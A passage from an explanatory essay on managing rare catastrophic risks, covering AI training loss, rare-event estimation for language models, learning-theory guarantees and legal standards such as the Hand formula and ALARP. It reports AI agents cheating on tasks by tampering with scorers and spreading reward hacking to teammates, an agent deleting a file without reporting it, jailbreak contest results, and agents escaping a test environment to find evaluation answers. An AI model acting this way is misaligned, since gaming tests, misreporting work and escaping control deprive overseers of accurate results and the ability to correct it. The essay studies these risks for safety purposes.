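The next-word loss used to train language models can give a rare bad output even less weight. If a model assigns a probability of 0.999999 to a harmless next word and one in a million to a harmful one, its loss is 0.000001 when the harmless word comes next. Eliminating the harmful possibility would reduce the loss by no more than that, however much damage the harmful word could do.

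### Risks that accumulate

A one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe may seem acceptable for one decision, but over a million such decisions the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. This is because the chance of avoiding catastrophe every time is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%. Over ten million decisions, the chance of a catastrophe is more than 99.99%. To keep the total risk over a million decisions down to 1%, the risk per decision must be about one in 100 million, and confirming that by testing would take about 300 million trials without a catastrophe.

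At an error rate of one in a million, a million decisions would produce one error on average. If errors were reversible, the other decisions would keep their value, but a catastrophe can also destroy the value of every decision that would have followed it.

Suppose a company can run a warehouse with either of two programs. Program A earns $1 per decision, but each decision carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fire that destroys the warehouse and ends all further earnings. Program B earns 90 cents per decision with no risk of fire. If the loss function counts the fire as a $100 loss, Program A averages about $0.9999 per decision and looks better than Program B. But over ten million decisions, Program A would earn only about $1 million on average before the fire, while Program B would earn $9 million.

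### Cases that differ from the sample

Even three million trials without a failure give little assurance about different kinds of cases. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests that have some unusual feature, and never on others. If one request in 10,000 has the feature during testing, the overall failure rate is one in a million. If one request in 100 has it after release, the failure rate rises to one in 10,000, although the model has not changed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that such shifts can make catastrophic failures much more common.

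Some people look for the bad cases on purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security startup, includes a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people tried to make AI models break their rules. They succeeded in 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Against the most resistant model, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding against that model within about 230 tries and a 95% chance within 1,000. But attackers learn from their failures, and anyone who finds a working attack can repeat it. In a similar contest in 2025, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attacks succeeded, and every system tested broke its own security rules, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

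A capable system can also bring about the bad cases itself. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A random sample of ordinary tasks would be unlikely to include this situation, which arose because the agents were pursuing a high score.

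### Estimating rates too low to observe

Researchers have started to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so one harmless answer shows little. But a developer can estimate the probability that the query would produce a harmful answer if someone asked it many times, which Jones and colleagues call the query's elicitation probability. The developer can estimate it even when every answer in the test was harmless.

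The highest elicitation probabilities matter most, and they tend to rise regularly as the number of queries grows. The method takes the ten highest values in a small test, uses logarithms to put them roughly on a straight line, and extends that line to the number of queries expected after release. It then calculates the overall risk by multiplying together every query's chance of a harmless answer and subtracting the product from one. The same calculation turned a one-in-a-million risk into 63%.

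The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single most dangerous query were that accurate. The method underestimated that query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

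Another approach makes the failure more common and then corrects for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes creating an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, then sampling from that version. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate is then 20% divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples. If those 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none was harmful.

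Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the work of building a second model by sampling only from the original. Their program pauses partway through the answers and uses signals from inside the model to shift computation toward those that seem to be heading for the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by splitting a rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance of following from the last, and chances that large are easy to measure.

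These methods greatly reduce the sampling problem and could give someone using the Hand formula a better value of P. But *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy. Researchers have to specify a harmful behavior before they can estimate its probability, so the estimate omits kinds of failure nobody has thought of. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt.

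### What an average cheating rate leaves out

In December 2026 Gray Swan published the rates at which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scored them. Each agent's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives results for eight of the 20 models, combining figures from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

| Model | Average cheating rate |
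|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough that a company choosing an agent for tasks like these, where it can check and redo the work, would have good reason to prefer the top models.

The averages are much less useful for judging the risk of a catastrophe. An average rate of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A power station's operator would want to know if that one scenario resembled the station's work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If an agent doesn't cheat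 in any of the five runs, its cheating rate on that variant could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

The rate also counts every cheat equally, although the harm from misbehaving agents varies widely. In Faisal's example, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 user-reported incidents, rates 40.7% of them as negligible and 3.4% as causing irreversible or critical harm. An AI model sorted these unverified reports, and people are probably more likely to report serious incidents, so the percentages don't estimate how often such harms occur. They do suggest that two agents with the same cheating rate could cause very different amounts of damage. UK AISI also warns that more capable models could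 do more harm even if their cheating rate stayed constant, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Finally, an agent's failure rate depends on its setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest. So a low rate for an agent working alone is weak evidence that the same agent will rarely cheat in a team. The failures are also not independent, so a company that runs 256 copies could have long periods with almost no cheating and then a great deal at once.

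### When average performance is enough

Christiano argued in 2021 that an average-case standard is still enough when stakes are low and developers can retrain the system. They can then train the model on the decisions that actually come up, without having to foresee the difficult ones. A failure missing from the original sample eventually appears in the data, and it does little damage because the stakes are low.

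Christiano states the goal in terms of regret, which is how much worse a learner does over a series of decisions than some standard of comparison. Here the standard is a model that behaves as its developers intend. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for total regret to be no more than a fixed multiple of ρ × k × √T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per decision would then approach zero as T increases.

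The limit on average regret can take a long time to become small. In the earlier example, a system could lose at most $100 per decision and made 1,000 decisions between retrainings. Without its fixed multiple, the limit is $100,000 divided by √T. After a million decisions that is $100, the same as losing the maximum every time. After ten billion decisions it is $1.

Mathematicians can prove limits of this form for gradient descent when the loss function is convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest region). A neural network's loss is not convex, and Christiano relies on a less formal argument that retraining will still work. Low stakes also do not guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change must happen in thousands of small steps. An AI system could still do great harm there if people did not understand the steps well enough to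 notice where they were leading.

When one decision can do irreparable damage, ρ is enormous and the limit on regret is no longer useful.

### Asking for help

When an action is too dangerous to try, a learner might ask someone about it instead. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyzes an agent that can either act or ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Each action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's.

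The standard goal in learning theory is regret that grows more slowly than T. If regret is the number of catastrophes, meeting that goal gives only weak protection, as the second and third columns of the table show. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero, as in the last column.

| Decisions (T) | Total regret if it grows as √T | Average per decision | Total regret if it shrinks as 1/T^(1/4) |
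|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Total regret can be lower when more decisions are planned, because the agent takes account of the planned number from the start and is more cautious at each step when that number is larger. Total regret does not fall during a run.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because people see whether a disaster happened but not how probable it was. In the Hand formula's terms, each question to the mentor is a precaution with burden B, but the agent can't compare B with P × L because it never learns P. It relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, which holds that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most proportional to how much the situations differ.

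Even with this assumption, safety is provably impossible in general. Any agent whose rate of asking falls toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments where the mentor would certainly avoid one.

The proof divides situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in them about half the time. In a typical version of the proof's environment, no wrong guess carries more than a one-in-20,000 risk of catastrophe, and the average risk is one in 40,000. But after about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has roughly a one-in-77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

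The result is different if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. For example, the mentor might take one action below some unknown temperature and another above it, so the agent learns about many other situations from each answer. The formal condition limits how complicated the possible patterns can be, and the agent must know what they are in advance. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose total regret and rate of asking both approach zero as T grows.

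The algorithm gives a weight to each pattern the mentor might be following and lowers the weights of those that conflict with the mentor's answers. It queries the mentor at occasional random times, which limits the number of mistakes. It also queries the mentor before taking any action that the mentor has not chosen in a similar enough situation. This limits the danger of each mistake, because the agent acts alone only when a similar situation has shown the action to be fairly safe.

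A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, since an agent that did nothing might manage that. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments in which the agent must also earn rewards and its actions can permanently change what happens next. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two options, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that can learn only by trying cannot tell beforehand which is which.

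Some earlier definitions of regret don't count the harm from an agent's bad choice, because they compare the agent with the best it could do from wherever it ended up. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes separate choices. If the mentor reaches the good outcome and the agent the bad one, the agent's regret keeps growing. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions about the mentor, the agent's average regret and the rate at which it asks for help can both approach zero, even if the environment is never reset.

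The guarantee is far from practical use, as Plaut and colleagues acknowledge. Ignoring constant factors, their limit on how often the agent asks for help is 1/T^(1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, the agent might ask about 3% of the time over a million decisions. With ten, it might ask 53% of the time, and reaching 1% would take 10⁴⁴ decisions. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how far each situation is from earlier ones, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. Because the agent is compared only with its mentor, low regret gives little protection if the mentor is reckless.

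### Would a larger penalty be enough?

A defender of expected-loss training could reply that only the loss function was wrong. In the warehouse example, any penalty above $100,000 for the fire would make program B look better, and the earnings at risk were worth millions. If the loss from a catastrophe is finite and the penalty includes everything the catastrophe would destroy, including the value of later decisions, then minimizing the true expected loss does minimize expected harm.

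But a penalty has no effect on a sample that contains no catastrophes. Suppose the penalty for the fire is $1 million, so that the fire's true expected cost is $1 per decision. If the company samples 100,000 of program A's decisions, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains no fire and the estimated cost per decision is zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least $10. Raising the penalty to $1 billion would increase the second estimate to at least $10,000 but leave the first at zero.

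Larger penalties also weaken learning theory's guarantees. *Online Learning 3* explains that in standard models, regret often grows in proportion to the gap between the best and worst possible results. In Christiano's formula, if the most one decision could cost rose from $100 to $1 billion, the system would have to make 10²⁴ decisions before the upper bound on average regret fell to $1.

A very large penalty can also make a model too cautious. A precaution is worthwhile when the probability of the loss exceeds B/L, so a $100 precaution against a $100 billion loss is worthwhile at any risk above one in a billion. A model that can't tell a one-in-a-million risk from no risk would have to take the precaution almost every time. That may be acceptable if the precaution is a quick question to a supervisor, but not if it means shutting down a hospital's computers.

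An earlier proposal, *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016), suggests that finding the catastrophes matters more than the size of the penalty. It considers events that must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour on a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. Christiano would judge a learner separately on its probability of causing a catastrophe and on its total reward if it causes none. Ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1, and the penalty for a catastrophe in training is only −1.

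Such a small penalty can work because the developer looks for catastrophes in advance instead of waiting for them to happen. Before each real task, a program searches every possible environment for one in which the agent would act catastrophically. A judge, who might be a person, decides which results count as catastrophic. The program adds any catastrophe it finds to the training data and searches again. If the agent is a competent learner and some safe way of behaving exists, this process eventually produces an agent for which the search finds no catastrophes.

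No computer could search every environment, so Christiano suggests training a second AI system to look for situations that make the first one fail. The developer then has to hope that if this adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, the real world will not either. Christiano thinks this would not be enough by itself. The judge could also be fooled, because a powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a person. A reader of the essay objected that it makes a strong assumption in supposing that some policy is safe whatever happens. Some environments would produce a catastrophe no matter what the agent did, so the judge would have to consider whether the agent's decision was at fault, and not only the outcome, much as a negligence court does.

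The search must also take place where failures do no harm. *Online Learning 2*, which describes other conditions under which an agent could learn to avoid catastrophes, points out that a separate training phase stops being safe if the system can escape its simulation. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

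## What does the law use instead of balancing when harm could be catastrophic?

Judges and legislators often depart from the Hand formula when a harm could be grave. Some of their rules still weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk, but favor safety. Others make an injurer pay even if it was careful, or require a government agency to describe the possible disaster before it acts. By contrast, one American statute limits the liability of nuclear reactor operators.

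### A small risk of grave harm

In August 1947 a batsman at Cheetham Cricket Club, near Manchester, hit a ball out of the ground. It struck Bessie Stone outside her house, almost 100 yards away. The ball had cleared a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch. Lord Porter, one of the judges, thought balls had reached the road about six times in 38 years. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, cleared the club of negligence.

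Lord Reid's reasoning differs most from Hand's because he refused to consider how hard the danger was to remove. He considered how likely a ball was to hit someone and how serious the injury would be. In his view, if the club could not play there without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. He excused the club only because he thought the risk was extremely small.

This approach considers P and L but ignores B, so it can be stricter or more lenient than the Hand formula. A club that creates a substantial risk must end it, whatever the cost, but a club that creates a smaller risk can ignore it, even if a $5 net would prevent $50 of expected harm. Lord Reid did not say how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

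In 1966, Lord Reid considered a small risk that would have been cheap to prevent in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, usually called *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*. A ship's engineers had carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing other ships, and their sparks set it alight. The trial judge found that the ship's officers would have thought the oil very difficult, but not impossible, to ignite on water. The Privy Council, a London court that heard appeals from Australia, held the ship's operator liable. Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it.

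This brings B back into the analysis for small risks and requires anyone who ignores one to give a reason. But the case was easy, because letting the oil escape was an offense and lost the ship money. B was therefore below zero, and the engineer would also have been negligent under the Hand formula at any probability of harm above zero. The Privy Council did not have to decide how much a shipowner must spend to avoid a tiny chance of an enormous fire. It also let people disregard far-fetched risks, and the two sides in the Large Hadron Collider dispute would have disagreed about whether a black hole was one.

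### Gross disproportion in British safety law

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable." Safety specialists call this standard ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Employers still weigh cost against risk, but they must take more care than the Hand formula requires.

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a man died when the supports of an underground roadway gave way. The board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal considered only the roadways that needed support, which made the burden much smaller. The choice of unit changed the result for Fennell's cricket fence in the same way. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner can leave the risk in place only if that sacrifice is in "gross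 disproportion" to the risk.

A checklist from a pipeline operators' association, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), summarizes the regulator's view of this test as a ratio of costs to benefits. In the notation of the Hand formula, an employer may omit a precaution only if

B > F × (P₀ − P₁) × L,

where F is the disproportion factor. If F is 1, this is the Hand formula. Consider the earlier $100 precaution that prevented only $50 of expected harm. The Hand formula does not require it, but a factor of 3 does, because $100 is less than $150.

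The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has no formula for F. It tells its inspectors to judge each case separately, allowing a higher F where the risks are greater. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, in which F was up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a company must subtract its own gains from the cost of a safety measure, including what it saves on replacing damaged equipment.

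The factor F makes the firm doing the dangerous job in the earlier example spend more on care. The firm now keeps spending until one more dollar prevents only 1/F dollars of expected harm.

| Factor | Care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Hand formula) | $230 | 1.0% | $100 | $330 |
| 2 | $300 | 0.5% | $50 | $350 |
| 3 | $340 | 0.33% | $33 | $373 |
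| 10 | $461 | 0.1% | $10 | $471 |

A factor of 10 doubles the spending on care and makes accidents ten times rarer, but it raises the total cost of each job by about $140.

Multiplying the expected harm by 10 has the same effect as multiplying L by 10, so the factor makes little difference when nobody knows P to within a factor of a thousand. On Posner's figures for the RHIC collider, it would raise the expected loss from $500 million to $5 billion, and both amounts exceed the collider's $400 million surplus. On the CERN physicists' limit, it would raise the expected loss from at most $10 million to at most $100 million, which is still below the surplus.

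The burden of proof may matter more than the factor. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the defendant was careless, but under British safety law the defendant has to prove that removing the risk was not reasonably practicable. Lord Jauncey confirmed this in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990) and said that the likelihood of the risk was important to the calculation. A company that has no idea what P is will struggle to show that the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE also does not let a company rely on cost-benefit analysis alone or use it to justify falling below established good practice.

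Regulators combine this test with an upper limit on probability, like aviation's target for catastrophic failures. They treat risks to individuals above the limit as unacceptable even if reducing them further would be impracticable, and may close a plant that exceeds it. They do not press companies to reduce risks that are already very low.

The main objection to ALARP is its cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), commissioned by the British government, argues that ALARP has sometimes led to demands for lower and lower risks with negligible benefit. One example is a radiation benchmark for people living near nuclear sites. Regulators had taken a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable and assumed that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's chance of a fatal cancer. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.02 millisieverts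 a year, a quarter of the dose from a transatlantic flight. Defenders of the benchmark say it is only the point at which inspectors should stop asking for improvements. The Taskforce replies that companies and inspectors treat it as a target.

There is also a legal objection. SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a compensation claim and predates the 1974 statute to which HSE now applies it. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a 2011 judgment of Britain's highest court that called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The Taskforce wanted to replace the test with simple proportionality, which Nail's law firm had proposed in almost the same terms.

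The UK government instead promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026. It also asked an expert panel to report by June on which nuclear risks are tolerable. In July the Office for Nuclear Regulation was still waiting for the panel's findings, but ONR (2026) proposed raising the benchmark from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts and renaming it so that it wouldn't be mistaken for a target. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late.

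### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts apply strict liability to a few especially dangerous activities. They must decide which activities qualify, but they do not have to compare B with P × L.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six considerations for courts: how high the risk is, how great the harm is likely to be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. The last allows some balancing, because a court can exempt a dangerous activity that is valuable enough. The *Restatement (Third)* dropped this consideration and kept two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon, which excludes driving.

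Posner, as a judge, gave strict liability a narrow scope in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A railroad tank car had leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, near Chicago, and the railroad wanted the chemical's manufacturer to pay for the cleanup without proof of negligence. Posner rejected the strict liability claim because careful handling of the car could have prevented the leak. In his view, strict liability is for risks that care cannot remove, where the best precaution may be to move the activity or do less of it.

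Some catastrophic risks are of that kind, such as the earlier $10 trillion loss whose probability could not fall below one in a million. Under strict liability, the firm would count the remaining $10 million of expected harm as a cost of the job and turn down any job worth less than that.

That assumes the firm could pay. A firm with $1 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so a one-in-a-million chance of disaster costs it only about $1,000 in expectation. Lawyers call such an injurer judgment-proof. Strict liability also depends on someone surviving to sue. It therefore works best for harms that are severe but small enough for the injurer or its insurer to cover, and it could work for AI developers only under the same condition.

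### Describing the worst case

The National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 American statute, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued a rule for cases where an agency lacked important information and could not get it, or could get it only at exorbitant cost. If the agency wanted to go ahead, it had to publish an analysis of the worst case and indicate how probable it was.

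The rule applied when information was missing, which is when the Hand formula is hardest to use. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court applied it to a plan to bring large oil tankers into Galveston Bay in Texas. The Army Corps of Engineers had to analyze what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo in the bay, even though such an accident was unlikely.

Agencies complained that the rule led to endless speculation, since someone can always imagine a worse case. In 1986 the Council replaced it with a rule that required agencies to consider catastrophic effects even if their probability was low, provided that the analysis had the support of credible scientific evidence and did not rest on pure conjecture. The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) and held that the statute itself did not require a worst-case analysis.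 It also stressed that the statute governs only how agencies reach decisions, so an agency that has honestly described a possible disaster may still take the risk.

The 1986 rule left open what an agency should do when a danger is credible but nobody can put a number on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to study a possible terrorist attack on a store of spent fuel at California's Diablo Canyon plant, partly because it could not quantify the risk. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a federal appeals court rejected that reason, holding that a risk is not necessarily remote just because no one can quantify it.

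Other reviewers may be less willing to proceed without a probability estimate. The LHC's opponents relied on the same environmental statute in Hawaii. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, warns that a court or regulator may feel compelled to dismiss the opponents' case as too speculative when the probability can't be quantified. To address this, Arvidsson develops Johnson's proposal that courts judge how reliable a safety assessment is. The reviewer would not estimate the probability of disaster or choose between rival theories, and an unfavorable finding would not automatically ban the activity.

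In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act, including the rule on low-probability catastrophes, and left each agency to write its own procedures. Agencies must still study reasonably foreseeable effects, but no government-wide regulation now establishes that these can include unlikely catastrophes. The same year, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about what to study.

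### Liability caps for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the operator of a nuclear plant less liable for a catastrophe than ordinary law would. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, but insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. The Act added $500 million of government money and barred claims above $560 million. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, of which the limit would have covered 8%.

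Each U.S. nuclear plant now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further relief if that money runs out.

In the Hand formula, the cap replaces L with a smaller number. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but only $16,000 of it falls within the cap, and other companies would pay most of that. An operator that considered only its liability would take too little care and run too many reactors.

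Defenders of the Act reply that an uncapped claim would not have been worth much more, because no utility has $100 billion. In exchange for the cap, operators must give up most of their legal defenses after a serious accident, so victims need not prove negligence, and they can collect from a fund larger than one company's assets. Since every operator pays for a serious accident at any plant, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. The Supreme Court found these arguments good enough to uphold the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

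The Act relies mostly on safety regulators to prevent disasters, because operators' liability is too small to do so. If the regulators make a mistake, the cap on liability gives operators less reason to correct it.

### Paying to wait

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the law professor Cass Sunstein discusses two general rules that legal scholars have proposed for catastrophes. Under one, which applies to irreversible harm, people should be willing to pay something to keep their options open until they know more.

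Suppose a dam would bring $100 million in benefits, but there is a 25% chance that the valley it would flood contains something worth $300 million. The expected loss is $75 million, so building now has an expected value of $25 million. If a one-year survey costing $10 million would show whether the valley contains it, the builder could wait and build only if it doesn't. Waiting has an expected value of 75% of $100 million, minus the $10 million for the survey, or $65 million.

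The Hand formula can give the same answer if a court treats waiting as the precaution. The burden of waiting is $35 million (the $10 million survey plus a 25% chance of giving up the $100 million dam), which is less than the $75 million of expected loss it prevents. A court that compared only building and never building would miss this answer.

Sunstein recognizes that irreversibility is an imprecise trigger for precaution. Nearly every decision is irreversible in some respect, since nobody can recover the time it took, and the money spent on a precaution may be unrecoverable too. The calculation also depends on learning something while waiting, so paying for the survey would achieve nothing if it could not settle what was in the valley.

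Sunstein's other rule concerns catastrophes. In its modest form, regulators should take the expected value of a catastrophe seriously even when the worst case is very unlikely, and should count indirect effects such as panic and economic disruption. They might also pay more than the expected loss to prevent it, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average claim. The rule corrects the inputs to balancing, but regulators still need some idea of P, the probability of harm.

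### The least bad worst outcome

When nobody can estimate P, a decision-maker could choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin.

Suppose a regulator can approve or ban a new fuel. Approving it gains $10 billion if the fuel is sound but loses $50 billion if it has a hidden flaw. Banning it loses $1 billion either way, because people keep using the old fuel. Under maximin, the regulator would choose the ban, because its worst outcome is a loss of $1 billion rather than $50 billion. The regulator would do so even if the chance of a flaw were one in a thousand, although approval would then have an expected gain of $9.94 billion.

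In "Maximin" (2020), Sunstein calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but finds it attractive in a few situations. In some of them, the worst case is likely enough or bad enough that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also justify removing it, so maximin adds nothing. It makes a difference mainly when the probabilities have fat tails, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem, or when nobody can assign probabilities at all. Even then, the rule is hard to defend if removing the danger would be extremely expensive or give up very large gains. Sunstein adds that maximin ignores the small or unknown chance of a "miracle" that a new technology may offer, a benefit as extreme as the feared disaster.

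Complete ignorance about P is also less common than it may seem. In the fuel example, the ban has the higher expected value only if the chance of a flaw is above about 18%. A regulator who knows that the chance is below 5% can approve the fuel without a more precise estimate. If the possible loss were much larger, the threshold would be so low that no one could be confident the chance was below it, and the argument for maximin would be stronger.

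### Every feasible precaution

Keating would use a different standard for irreparable injuries, such as death or permanent disability. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), he argues that people who impose significant risks of such injuries should take every feasible precaution, stopping only when more precaution would threaten the activity's survival. The standard reflects his view that physical safety is especially urgent because people need it to do almost anything else.

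American law contains a standard like this. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires the government to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible." In 1981 the textile industry argued that limits on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, had to pass a cost-benefit test. The Supreme Court disagreed in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* and read "feasible" as meaning "capable of being done." A year earlier, in a case about benzene, the Court had required the government to show a significant risk before regulating. The standard therefore applies only above a threshold of risk, as Lord Reid's does.

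In *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010), the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner (the judge's son) criticize such standards for making safety depend on what an industry can afford. If a job is worth $280 to the firm in the earlier example, the firm must spend almost $280 on care, which reduces the risk of an accident to about 0.6%. If an equally dangerous job is worth $2,000, the firm must spend almost $2,000, which reduces the risk to about one in five billion. The people at risk in the first job get far less protection because the work is less profitable.

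Keating can reply that the Hand formula is arbitrary too, since it lets a firm leave a grave risk in place whenever removing it costs slightly too much. But his threshold works poorly for catastrophes. If "significant" refers to probability alone, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone may not qualify. If it also reflects the number of people who would die, applying the rule requires combining P and L, which the rule was meant to avoid.

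### Spending up to a limit

Richard Posner prefers to keep cost-benefit analysis even when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown. In *Catastrophe*, he describes how to set a range for spending to reduce the danger. Officials should spend at least as much as is clearly worthwhile on any reasonable estimate, and stop before the cost clearly exceeds any plausible benefit. Between those limits they have to use judgment.

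He also suggests running the calculation backward. If a government spends $1 billion a year to prevent a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, the spending is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly probability by at least one in 100,000. Experts who cannot estimate a probability may still be able to say whether that figure is absurdly high or low.

This approach works well for cheap precautions but badly for the most disputed decisions. The published limits on the RHIC's risk implied expected losses ranging from far below the collider's surplus to far above it. The approach would therefore justify an independent safety review but would not settle whether to close the collider. It also needs a value for L, and Posner's value for human extinction is open to Johnson's criticisms.

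### Precautions that create other risks

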